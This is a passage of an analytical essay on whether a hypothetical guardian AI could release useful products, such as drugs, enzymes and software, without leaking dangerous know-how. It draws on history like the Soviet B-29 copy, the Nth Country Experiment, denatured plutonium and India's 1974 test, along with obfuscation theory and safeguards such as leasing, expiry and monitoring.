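The remaining disagreement is about how close researchers may come to making a mirror organism. The main example is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It could make mirror proteins much more easily than chemists can. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line, and participants in a workshop at the US National Academies suggested that it might open a path to a system that copies itself. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu is less worried. His *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025) objects to letting fears about organisms in the distant future obscure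 how much remains unknown. According to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, he also told *Nature* that making a mirror ribosome could dramatically speed up progress. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* observes that no established mechanism exists for deciding which work to restrict and which only to monitor.

The two questions apply to the product, not to how people should make it. Chemists can already make a short mirror peptide without a guardian, so closing all of mirror biology, as in the example at the start, would end research they can do safely. The guardian becomes useful for long mirror proteins that need something like a mirror ribosome. Governments can now either allow that tool in ordinary laboratories or give up what it might produce. A guardian could use the ribosome in a sealed facility and release only the proteins. Product-only release is most useful when the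 product is harmless but the most practical way to make it is hazardous.

RAND's strategy, however, relies on openness. According to the summary reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, its researchers consider secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials are available worldwide and many countries have the skills. A guardian that could police every laboratory would make secrecy feasible, but it could still be destabilizing, because a government that could not see into the sealed facility might suspect that a rival had access to it. Adamala and colleagues also want any research on countermeasures to take place in an open, international setting, so that people will trust it.

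The debate over mirror life also weakens one argument for secrecy, Nielsen's persuasion paradox, which is that proving a danger may require describing it. Adamala and colleagues publicly persuaded WHO and the UN board with general arguments about immunity and ecology, years before anyone could build the organism. Where a hazard can be explained that way, a guardian would not need to ask people to believe it without an explanation.

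### Software security, manufacturing and pure theory

Software security does badly on both questions. A program that helps a hospital find the flaws in its records system before criminals do can also find those flaws for the criminals. Releasing the program therefore releases the capability itself, which is why some AI developers limit access to their strongest security models. A report that describes a flaw also shows readers where to attack.

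The guardian could still repair the hospital's system itself without saying what had been wrong, although an attacker might use the repaired program to find the flaw in copies that nobody had updated. Or it could write a new records system from scratch, which would reveal less about the old one. Either way the hospital would be more secure, but its engineers would not learn how to avoid the same mistake. Closing the field would also be difficult, because anyone with a computer can look for flaws. A guardian would have to monitor ordinary programming, which is much more intrusive than watching a few biology laboratories.

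General-purpose manufacturing fails mainly on the first question. A metalworker's lathe is useful because it can cut almost any round part, including gun parts, and nobody knows how to build one that can cut every part except those. An advanced machine that could make nearly anything would have the same problem on a larger scale. Drexler's limited assemblers avoid the problem by giving up the wide range of products that makes such a machine valuable. The guardian could keep more of that range by running the machines itself and filling orders, much as companies now make DNA to order for biologists.

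The guardian would then have to judge each order. A request for a bomb is easy to refuse, but someone could order ten harmless parts under ten names and assemble them at home. To catch this, the guardian would need to know who was ordering what and why. People would get nearly all the goods the machines could make, but they would lose a great deal of privacy. They would also lose the chance to discover something useful by tinkering, since they would have to know what they wanted before they ordered it.

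In pure theory there may be nothing to hand out except the knowledge. The guardian could tell mathematicians that a famous conjecture is true, and they could build on the answer, but most of them want the proof because it would show them why. Researchers also want the explanation in much of cosmology and in the study of how life began. Few of these subjects are dangerous, so a guardian would have no reason to close most of them.

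The origin of life is a harder case. According to the British experts, nobody understands how to get from biological molecules to a cell that reproduces itself. Many scientists want to know this for its own sake, and one way to find out is to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. But the experts also consider the ability to build such a cell a prerequisite for mirror life. Adamala and colleagues thought that much of this research should continue, because it is very valuable to basic science and much of it does not directly enable anyone to make a mirror bacterium. A more cautious guardian might close the field. It could still release any medicines that came out of the research, but biologists could not learn from them how a cell can arise from molecules.

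## What a released product gives away

Chemists can learn a good deal from a medicine even when its maker explains nothing. The first half of premise 4, that the guardian's products do not reveal the understanding it withheld, depends on how much chemists can learn this way.

A released product shows that it can be made. People who examine it may also learn what it contains, how it works and how to make more of it. Each is usually harder to learn than the one before, though people sometimes copy a product without learning how it works.

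Copying a released product does no harm by itself. If the guardian releases a cure and a factory in Hyderabad works out how to make the same pill, more patients get the cure. But while learning to make a product, chemists might pick up a method that also makes something forbidden. For example, they might build a mirror ribosome to copy a long mirror protein, and the same ribosome could be used to make something forbidden.

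### Knowing that it can be done

The atomic bomb is the standard example of an existence proof, which shows that something can be done. Nobody could be sure that such a bomb would explode until the first test in July 1945, and three weeks later the bombing of Hiroshima showed the whole world that it would. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government also published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the project. It left out the design of the bomb but described the processes that had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, so a foreign government could learn which processes were worth building.

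The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes as "much sooner than expected by Western experts". The Soviet designers knew much more than that a bomb was possible. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, recounts that Soviet intelligence knew of the Western research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the Americans would test the following month. The Soviet case therefore shows little about how much it helped just to know that a bomb could work.

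A software case from 2026 shows more clearly how knowing that something exists helps people find it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source developer who had heard roughly what an unpublished security flaw was about. From that alone, his AI agents found the flaw before the public fix was available. Someone who knows that a flaw exists, and roughly where, can search only that part of a large program and keep going after failures that would make others give up.

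How much an announcement helps other researchers depends on how far it narrows their search. If the guardian says only that a certain infection is curable, they still have most of medicine to look through, but they have much less if they know that the cure is a mirror peptide. The guardian could avoid naming the field, but any chemist with a sample of the drug could tell what kind of molecule it is. Outsiders may also make the same discovery without a hint, as academics did when they invented public-key cryptography a few years after British government cryptographers did so in secret.

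### Taking the product apart

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it kept the aircraft. It had no comparable bomber, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one apart and measured the pieces. Their version, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947.

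The Soviet engineers copied the B-29 without Boeing's help, but they relied on an existing aircraft industry. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so the engineers had to reconsider the thickness of parts all over the aircraft, which they could do because they already knew how to design bombers. If someone had given a B-29 to the Wright brothers in 1903, they would have learned that huge metal aircraft could fly, and they could have copied the shape of the wing, but they could not have made the engines. A guardian's customers might be even further behind the guardian than the Wrights were behind Boeing. That gap would protect its manufacturing methods well and its products' mechanisms fairly well, but people with good enough instruments could still work out what a product is made of.

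Instruments for analysing a released product are already very good. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine consists of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein, inside tiny particles of fat. In 2021 Andrew Fire, Massa Shoura and colleagues at Stanford read the RNA sequences of this vaccine and one other from the drops left in used vials. They used standard methods and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to keep the empty vials, according to Vice's *Stanford Scientists Reverse Engineer Moderna Vaccine, Post Code on Github*. They posted the Moderna sequence online on 23 March 2021, according to The Independent.

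The published sequence was not enough on its own to make the vaccine. In June 2021 the World Health Organization and its partners chose Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach other countries to make it. They asked Moderna and Pfizer to share their know-how, and neither responded. *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine* (Cullinan, 2022) reports that Afrigen's scientists started from the published sequence and produced a laboratory version in two months. They did not know the proportions of the fats or the mixing conditions, and had to find these by experiment.

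Martin Friede, who coordinated the project for WHO, estimated in February 2022 that South Africa could have had an approved vaccine in 12 to 18 months with a manufacturer's help, but would need at least three years without it. It has taken longer. In April 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool (2025), a public health body that supports the project, announced good results from a toxicology study in animals. In May 2026, nearly five years after Afrigen took on the task, South Africa's regulator certified the company to make material for early clinical trials (Cullinan, 2026, *‘Failure was Never an Option’*).

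Moderna's silence explains only part of this delay. The Medicines Patent Pool (2023) also lists long waits for equipment, shortages of raw materials of the required grade, and little technical support from suppliers. COVID-19 had also become less urgent by then. A determined government with a large drug industry would probably have been faster.

Afrigen began by copying a vaccine for one disease and now has a general method, which it is teaching to 15 partners, including organisations in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Vietnam. They are using it to develop products for diseases from cancer to dengue. This was the purpose of the programme and is a success for public health, but in a restricted field it would be the outcome that premise 4 rules out.

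### Working out the mechanism

People can learn how a drug works by studying cases where it fails. When some bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, biologists compare their genes with those of bacteria the drug still kills, and the differences often point to the part of the cell that the drug attacks. A guardian could not prevent this without keeping doctors from noticing which patients did not recover.

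The guardian AI would also reveal information whenever it corrected a mistake, as software makers do when they publish a patch that repairs a security flaw.

AI has made it much quicker to turn a patch into an attack on copies that haven't been updated. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* is a commentary by a researcher whose team studied a patch for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, in May 2026. Using an AI agent, the team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch came out, although a person had to step in once when the agent got stuck. The researcher estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. Drupal had announced in advance that an important patch was coming, which gave the team time to prepare.

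Attackers can exploit a disclosed software flaw within days. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a November 2026 Google report. In one case, security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day of learning about two flaws in a system that manages office printers. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker was hitting hundreds of organisations. Google also found an AI system that turned published repairs into attacks on websites with no human directing it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) estimates that AI has cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

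The average time between a patch and when attacks begin is weak evidence of how quickly people learn from patches, because it includes flaws that attackers found for themselves before any patch existed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attacks in 2025 began on average seven days before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier averages as 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

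The same thing could happen with medicines. Suppose the guardian withdraws a drug because it damages the liver and replaces it with a version that differs in one part of the molecule. Chemists who compare the two will learn which part caused the damage, and perhaps something about how the drug works. The guardian could hide this by changing many parts at once or starting with a different compound, but patients would then be taking a less familiar drug.

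### What slows copying

Physical products take much longer to copy than software, partly because making them relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and do not fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons depend on such knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, it argues, anyone who later wanted a bomb would face something closer to "reinvention rather than simply copying".

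Their evidence includes the Soviet bomb. The Soviets had Fuchs's description, excellent physicists and top priority from Stalin, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, but the designers also had to develop the engineering skills themselves. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different bomb, although several British scientists had worked on the original. The physicists at Los Alamos had also underestimated the work at first. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

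Tools and materials matter as well. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, lists some of what a country needs to build a bomb besides the will: plutonium or enriched uranium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money and somewhere to test. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad but, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, still needed time to learn how to run it.

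Tacit knowledge would protect a guardian from copying better than it protected the Manhattan Project. The people who knew how to build the first bombs could talk, defect, or take jobs elsewhere. No human would have the practical skill behind a guardian's products, so a copier could not hire a retired technician or ask one for a demonstration.

#### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence against relying on tacit knowledge comes from the Livermore weapons laboratory. In 1964 its managers asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. They wanted to find out how hard this would be for the "Nth country", the next one to want a bomb. Robert Selden joined the project the next year. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the record and an account of the project.

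The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two types used in 1945. After about three person-years of work, they had a final design that they considered credible without a test. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

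The three physicists thought they had two advantages over the Manhattan Project scientists. They knew a bomb could be built, and they had two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and nuclear physics. They also had help from the laboratory's computers. Frank put all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the result, but the government has blacked out so much of the main critique that its objections are unclear.

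Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment showed only that three clever people could produce a convincing design. The report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about 60 million dollars at 1960s prices, and that running them would take several hundred people and about 10 million dollars a year. This is compatible with the Soviet experience. Published research and the knowledge that a bomb was possible made the design easier, but a country still had to pay to make the material and do the difficult work of turning a drawing into a working weapon.

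To avoid giving anything away by accident, the managers also required the physicists to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. In person, the physicists might have learned from a surprised look that they were on the right track. A guardian would face this problem every day. If it answered most questions about biology and declined a few, people could map the restricted field from the refusals. It could make this harder by declining many harmless questions too, but then some people with good reasons for asking would not get answers.

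#### Copiers with AI help

Future copiers would have AI to help them, which Dobson and Selden did not. AI already helps a great deal with copying software, because an agent can do the whole job on a computer, including testing whether the result works. There is no comparable evidence yet for drugs or machines. An AI can suggest how to mix the fats in a vaccine, but someone still has to mix them, and the equipment may take months to arrive. Weapons designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi in the 1990s insisted that even computer codes of up to a million lines did not remove the need for human judgement.

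That may change, since an AI system that watches thousands of failed experiments could record much of what laboratory workers learn by practice. The guardian could prevent people from using such systems to study a restricted field, but it would have to monitor what everyone asked them. It would also have to plan decades ahead, because somebody could keep a pill in a freezer for thirty years and analyse it with instruments that didn't exist when the guardian released it.

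### Whether a product can reveal only what it does

Ideally, a guardian would release products that people can use but never learn from. Cryptographers have studied how to do this for software through program obfuscation, which means scrambling a program's code so that it still works but nobody can understand it. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021), a research workshop report, describes the hope of sending whole programs into the world "without anyone figuring out how they work".

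The ideal, called virtual black-box obfuscation, is that someone who has the scrambled code can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by entering inputs and reading the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) calls their proof the first major result in the field.

The proof uses two programs. Program A contains a very long key and a very long password. It prints the password if given the key and zero if given anything else. Program B contains the same key and password, along with a secret. It takes another program as input, runs that program on the key, and prints the secret if the password comes out.

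A person who can only type inputs into the two programs will never see the secret, because guessing the key would take longer than the age of the universe. But a person who has the code of program A can give it to program B as an input and get the secret without understanding the code. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because the scrambled version still turns the key into the password. Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one that gives away its secret to anyone who has a working copy.

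The proof shows that some programs leak however anyone scrambles them, not that every program does. Programs A and B are artificial, and nobody would want to use them. But a guardian still could not rely on a universal scrambling method and would have to consider each program separately.

#### The weaker guarantee

Barak's proof left open a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. The goal is to scramble programs so that, if two of the same length always give the same answers, nobody can tell in any reasonable time which one a scrambled copy came from. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and the other might multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result.

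For a guardian, this would mean that a scrambled program reveals no more than the least revealing program of the same length that does the same job. That is a strong guarantee, but for some tasks even the least revealing program may give away the important idea.

For years cryptographers could not construct such an obfuscator from assumptions they trusted. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, showed how to do it. Speed remained a problem, and the workshop report lists it among the open questions. If obfuscation became practical, according to the report, developers should be able to patch software without revealing the flaws, which would remove one of the leaks described above.

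The guarantee also has a limit that matters for a guardian with many products. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that the black-box ideal fails for many ordinary cryptographic functions, as well as artificial ones, when the person examining the code also has certain related information. The result assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all programs. A guardian's customers would always have other information, such as textbooks, older versions of the product and the rest of its catalogue.

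#### Functions that nobody can learn by using them

The guardian could keep the program and just answer requests, so customers see only the outputs. Whether they can work out the rule depends on the function. If a machine doubles a number and adds three, two or three tries are enough to guess the rule. Other functions seem impossible to learn however often people use them. A pseudo-random function, for example, uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks like random noise. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that someone could see millions of inputs and outputs and still not be able to predict the next output. The chip in a bank card relies on a similar idea. It answers a new challenge at every purchase without revealing its key.

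Unlike cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable, a medicine has to act predictably. Doctors must know what dose to give and whom it might harm, and every regularity they rely on gives pharmacologists a clue to how the drug works. The clues may be too coarse to reveal the mechanism. People took aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Researchers lacked modern laboratories for most of that time, but they knew the molecule from the start.

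#### Physical objects

Barak's theorem concerns someone who holds a program's complete code and can feed it to another program. A pill has no equivalent of that step, so the theorem does not show that sealed machines or opaque drugs are impossible. The encouraging results do not carry over either, because indistinguishability obfuscation relies on a hard mathematical problem to hide the steps of a computation, and no such problem hides the arrangement of atoms in a drug. A chemist with a sample and good instruments can usually find the drug's structure, and if she can also make the molecule, she can copy the drug without understanding it.

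Some products combine hardware and software. An implant that releases insulin might contain a pump, which any engineer could examine, and a program that decides how much to release. Obfuscation could protect the program even after someone had opened the case, but the physical device might still leak information through effects that a mathematical description of the program leaves out, such as power consumption. In the late 1990s cryptographers recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring how much power the chips used. A case that destroys its contents when anyone opens it, like Drexler's sealed laboratory, would help, but it would have to work in every copy sold, because a chemist could analyse the device if a single case failed.

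### Imitating an AI model from its answers

People can sometimes acquire a capability from outputs alone, as they do with AI models. In a technique called distillation, an imitator sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can then do some of what the original does, even though the imitator has never seen the original's code or training data. Developers now treat this as a form of theft. *M-Trends 2026* warns that such attacks threaten intellectual property by extracting the proprietary logic of valuable models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists distillation first in its subtitle.

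Distillation works because a model's answers follow patterns that another model can learn, whereas the outputs of a pseudo-random function show no pattern that anyone can find. The guardian's more valuable services would probably resemble the AI model. Suppose it offered an adviser that designed a safe drug for any infection a doctor described. A group that collected enough of its answers could train its own drug designer, which might also design poisons. The group would gain a dangerous capability without any understanding of it, because people cannot work out in any detail why a model gives its answers by looking at its internal numbers.

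The guardian would do better to have the adviser answer only narrow questions than to limit how many questions each customer asks, since customers could pool their answers. A service that recommends one of twelve existing drugs gives an imitator much less to learn from than one that designs new molecules.

### The risk from ten thousand products

Small risks add up across many products, just as they do across many dangerous experiments. If the guardian releases 10,000 products and each independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of giving away something catastrophic, the chance of at least one such leak is about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk near 1 per cent, each product's risk could be no more than about one in a million.

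No record of safe releases could establish that the risk was so low. Even 10,000 releases without a leak would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the average risk was below about 0.03 per cent per product, a bound 300 times too high. Some leaks might also go unnoticed for years. The guardian would have to rely on its own analysis of each product, and people would have to trust that analysis.

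The risks are also not really independent. If the guardian made 500 drugs by the same method, one clever analysis could expose the method behind all of them. If each product's risk stays at 0.01 per cent, this connection makes a leak somewhere in the catalogue less likely than it would be with independent risks. In the extreme case, where either every product leaks or none does, the total risk is just 0.01 per cent, but a leak would expose everything at once. The guardian could limit the damage by using unrelated methods for different products, but this would create more separate chances of a leak.

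Products can also leak information in combination. Ten thousand products make 49,995,000 pairs. If each pair had a one in a billion chance of revealing something that neither product reveals alone, the total risk from pairs would be about 5 per cent, even if every product was safe by itself. Larger groups would add to the risk.

Policing helps, since a leak becomes a catastrophe only if someone uses what leaked. If the guardian stopped 99 out of 100 attempts, and each leak led to only one attempt, the total risk from products with a 0.01 per cent risk each would fall back to about 1 per cent. But a leaked method stays available, and after a hundred attempts the chance that at least one succeeded would again be about 63 per cent.

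The guardian could also release less. The total risk from a hundred products, at 0.01 per cent each, is about 1 per cent, the same as from 10,000 products at one in a million each. If the guardian could not make its products any safer, it would have to limit its releases to treatments for the diseases that kill the most people and leave many others untreated.

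## Putting a safe product to a dangerous use

A product that revealed nothing about its design could still do great harm if someone used it for a purpose its maker never intended. Repurposing a product in this way takes much less knowledge than reverse engineering it, because people don't have to find out what it contains or how to make it. They only have to know what it does, which every user knows. The hijackers of September 2001 could not have built an airliner, but they were able to use airliners as weapons because a few of them had taken flying lessons.

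Suppose the guardian releases an enzyme that dissolves a common plastic, so that towns can clean their rivers. No human chemist can make it or explain how it works. But anyone who has seen it clear a riverbank can guess that it would also dissolve the plastic insulation on electrical cables. The guardian cannot hide this effect, because people want the enzyme to dissolve plastic. Secrecy therefore does little to support the second half of premise 4, that the guardian's products do not give people a dangerous capability.

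People also find good uses that a product's makers did not intend. Doctors first prescribed minoxidil for high blood pressure, then noticed that their patients were growing hair. Millions of people now use it to treat hair loss, though researchers still do not fully understand why it works. A guardian that prevented every unintended use would also prevent discoveries like this one.

### Denatured plutonium

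*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) relied on denatured fuel to keep licensed power stations safe. According to the report, nobody could use this fuel in a bomb "by any methods we now know" without first removing its contaminant. The report's consultants doubted that anyone would find a cleverer method and were certain that finding one would take a very large effort, but they did not think it impossible in principle.

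Time magazine called this passage cryptic but also the heart and soul of the plan. Only a handful of people knew how denaturing worked, so everyone else had to take the claim on trust.

On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the plan, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve leading scientists from the bomb project, two of whom, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had helped write the plan. The scientists said that the public had misunderstood denaturing because the technical facts were secret. They pointed out that the plan had never claimed denaturing alone could provide adequate safety, and that it could not. In some cases the contaminant would make a weapon much less effective but not impossible.

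They also thought denaturing would probably delay a country by between one and three years, while it built plants to remove the contaminant and processed enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they thought it unwise to count on even one year if the country might already have such plants, so the fuel's safety depended partly on what other facilities its owner had.

The international monopoly never came about, and a few years later the United States began spreading nuclear technology abroad under Atoms for Peace. Power stations produce plutonium that already contains a good deal of the kind the consultants would have added as a contaminant. Many engineers hoped to extract this "reactor-grade" plutonium and use it as fuel. In *Nuclear Power and Weapons* (2011), the former US nuclear regulator Victor Gilinsky recalls that defenders of this plan first argued that plutonium from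 commercial reactors was unsuitable for weapons. He says that they were wrong, and that American weapons laboratories gave international briefings in 1976 to correct the mistake.

By then the American government had known for fourteen years that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in a nuclear explosive. In 1962 it exploded a device at the Nevada Test Site that used reactor-grade plutonium from Britain. The US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons and dates the disclosure to July 1977. The Department explains that this plutonium is much more radioactive than the kind usually used in weapons, which makes weapons harder to design, manufacture and store. Contamination of this kind therefore hinders bomb makers but does not stop them.

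The Department does not publish the plutonium's exact composition, because it might help other countries build weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely the plutonium resembled that from a modern power station, or whether the designers needed a new method to use it. They have to rely on the Department's statement that the test, together with its other records, shows that weapons can be built from reactor-grade plutonium.

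For fifteen years, a few officials knew about a danger unknown to most people planning to use plutonium as fuel. In his 1970s article *Plutonium, proliferation, and policy*, Gilinsky complained of confusion on the subject in the United States and abroad, and thought that some of it had been encouraged. A guardian that discovered a misuse of its own product would have to decide whether to warn people. A warning would explain why they should give up the product, but it would also reveal that the misuse works. The American government eventually announced the result and kept the details secret, and a guardian would probably do the same.

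### India's explosion of 1974

A supplier can also forbid the dangerous use, as Canada and the United States tried to do with India. Canada supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

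Both suppliers, Canada and the United States, had seen the danger. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) recounts that Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In October 1970 the State Department told India that nobody could distinguish a "peaceful nuclear explosion" from a weapons test.

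But India insisted that it could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, and that explosives could be peaceful. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department telegram, noted that India did not accept the American reading of the agreement. Indian officials had said publicly only that they were studying peaceful explosions, and Schneider found no deceit in this. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) is harsher, saying that India cheated on its commitments and now admits it was testing a weapon design. Either way, the safeguard depended on the meaning of "peaceful", which the user decided.

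The case is weaker evidence about whether people can repurpose a product they do not understand. India's scientists knew a great deal about nuclear physics and had their own plant for extracting plutonium, whereas a guardian's customers would have no comparable knowledge of a restricted field.

It is better evidence of how little a supplier can do afterwards. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union took over as supplier. CIRUS ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. Canada began to revive nuclear cooperation with India in 2005, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has since announced a new agreement under which a Canadian company is to supply India again.

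A guardian would have no rivals to undercut it in this way. In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) explained that the United States could not control the spread of plutonium technology by itself because it no longer had a monopoly. A guardian would have a monopoly and could enforce its own definition of "peaceful".

### Misuses that nobody has thought of yet

Suppliers usually tighten their rules after someone has broken them or found a way around them. The Indian test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries agreed on conditions for nuclear sales. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes both parts of the group's guidelines as responses to events that had exposed gaps in the controls. The Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* says that a consensus for tougher controls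 formed only after the Gulf War, when Western governments discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone.

In these cases experts had thought of the misuse beforehand. Designers of most products can check only the uses they know or can imagine, while people who want to cause harm look for others. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of home cameras, video recorders and routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used them to flood websites with so much traffic that the sites stopped working. A single hijacked camera could do little, so a manufacturer that tested one camera at a time would have missed the danger.

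A product can also become dangerous when something else changes. Suppose the guardian's enzyme dissolves a plastic used only for packaging. Twenty years later, surgeons start implanting artificial heart valves made from the same plastic. Nobody has altered the enzyme or learned how it works, but the enzyme in thousands of garden sheds could now be used to poison anyone with one of the new valves. An invention could have the same effect, such as a cheap additive that makes the enzyme attack other plastics.

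### Whether a superintelligence could find the misuses first

One reply is that a superintelligent guardian would search for misuses before releasing anything, and would do it far better than any human designer, because it would understand how the enzyme works better than the people trying to abuse it. The history of plutonium gives this reply some support. The people who publicly qualified the claims for denaturing in 1946, and those who tested reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, worked for the American weapons programme, which knew more about bombs than anyone else.

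The enzyme's physical behaviour would be the easiest thing for a guardian to predict, because it could test the enzyme on every known plastic at every temperature. But it would also have to predict what people will own and build, including things they invent in the fields that remain open. The plastic that surgeons choose for a heart valve may depend on the price of a raw material or on which company wins a lawsuit. A superintelligence would forecast such things better than people do, but it could not forecast them reliably decades ahead.

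The guardian would also have to find dangerous uses before a huge number of users did. If ten million people each use a product once a day, they try it more than three and a half billion times a year, in places and combinations that no tester would choose. Most mean no harm, but they post what they notice online, where someone else may see a harmful use for it. If the guardian released 10,000 products, each with ten seriously harmful uses, and found 99.9 per cent of those uses, it would still miss about a hundred.

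The guardian's forecasts would have to stay accurate for as long as any working copy of the product exists. A pill that spoils after two years needs a two-year forecast, but the CIRUS reactor ran for fifty years, and plutonium lasts for tens of thousands of years.

The guardian could shorten this period by repeating the search as the world changes. It would not need to foresee the heart valves twenty years in advance if it could withdraw the enzyme as soon as surgeons began to test them. It would only need to look as far ahead as a withdrawal takes, which would be a month if it could collect every bottle in that time. The reply therefore works well only for products that the guardian can withdraw quickly.

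### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to give each person too little to do harm. The 1946 consultants thought that even the combined fuel from many of their small research reactors would be too little. A guardian could sell its enzyme in bottles that each clean ten metres of riverbank. That would suit a household with a garden on the river, but a town with 40 kilometres of bank would need 4,000 bottles. The guardian would also have to record how many bottles each person bought, or someone could collect them from friends and neighbours. These records would reduce buyers' privacy, and the guardian could do without them only if the product were harmless even in bulk.

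Lease and return, which the consultants proposed for denatured fuel, would suit durable goods such as machines, but not consumables such as pills. It works only if the owner can make people return the goods, which a guardian, by assumption, could do. People who leased a machine could not modify it, lend it to a friend, sell it or leave it to their children, and they might resent the owner. In 1975, according to the Wilson Center, French diplomats feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see the suppliers as a "cartel". Countries that had to lease their most important machines from a guardian would have more reason to complain.

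A product could also expire by itself. The enzyme might lose its strength a week after leaving the factory, and a machine might stop after a year. This would leave fewer old copies for anyone to misuse, and the guardian would not have to forecast so far ahead. It would also take away almost no privacy, since nobody has to watch the user. The main drawback is that the product would be less useful. A hospital could not keep a reserve for an epidemic, a village cut off by snow would run out, and a patient with an implant might need an operation every year to replace it. Some products would also be hard to design this way, and users might find ways to slow the decay, such as keeping the enzyme in a freezer.

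Supervised use gives stronger protection because the product never leaves the supervisor's hands. Many people who take methadone for opioid addiction have to swallow each dose in front of a pharmacist or nurse, so they cannot save it up or sell it. The rule works fairly well, but a patient who has to visit a pharmacy every day finds it harder to hold a job or travel, and other customers may see why she is there. For the enzyme, the guardian could send its own crew to clean the river. The town would get a clean river but have no control over the enzyme, because it would never possess any. That loss of control seems acceptable for a treatment that people need once, but a serious drawback for something they use every day.

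Monitoring means letting people keep the product and watching what they do with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspections, seals and remote monitoring to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. A watchful observer might have pieced together the signs before India's nuclear test. Canadian officials had noticed that India had stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium, and the American atomic energy representative in India grew suspicious when its main nuclear laboratory refused him access for an approved experiment. A guardian would not neglect one subject because it was busy with another, but the National Security Archive found that Washington had given the Indian program a low priority, and American intelligence agencies had put the odds that India had decided to test at about even.

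Even an attentive observer has to tell misuse from ordinary use. Schneider's telegram quotes the Canadian nuclear regulator's 1972 opinion that enough material for a first device could easily go missing and be passed off as scrap or processing losses. In a home, misuse can be even harder to distinguish from ordinary use. A man who pours the enzyme onto a plastic bottle and a man who is about to pour it onto a cable look alike until the last few seconds. To stop the second man, the guardian would have to watch both closely. Monitoring restricts people's use of a product very little, but it intrudes on their privacy more than any other safeguard.

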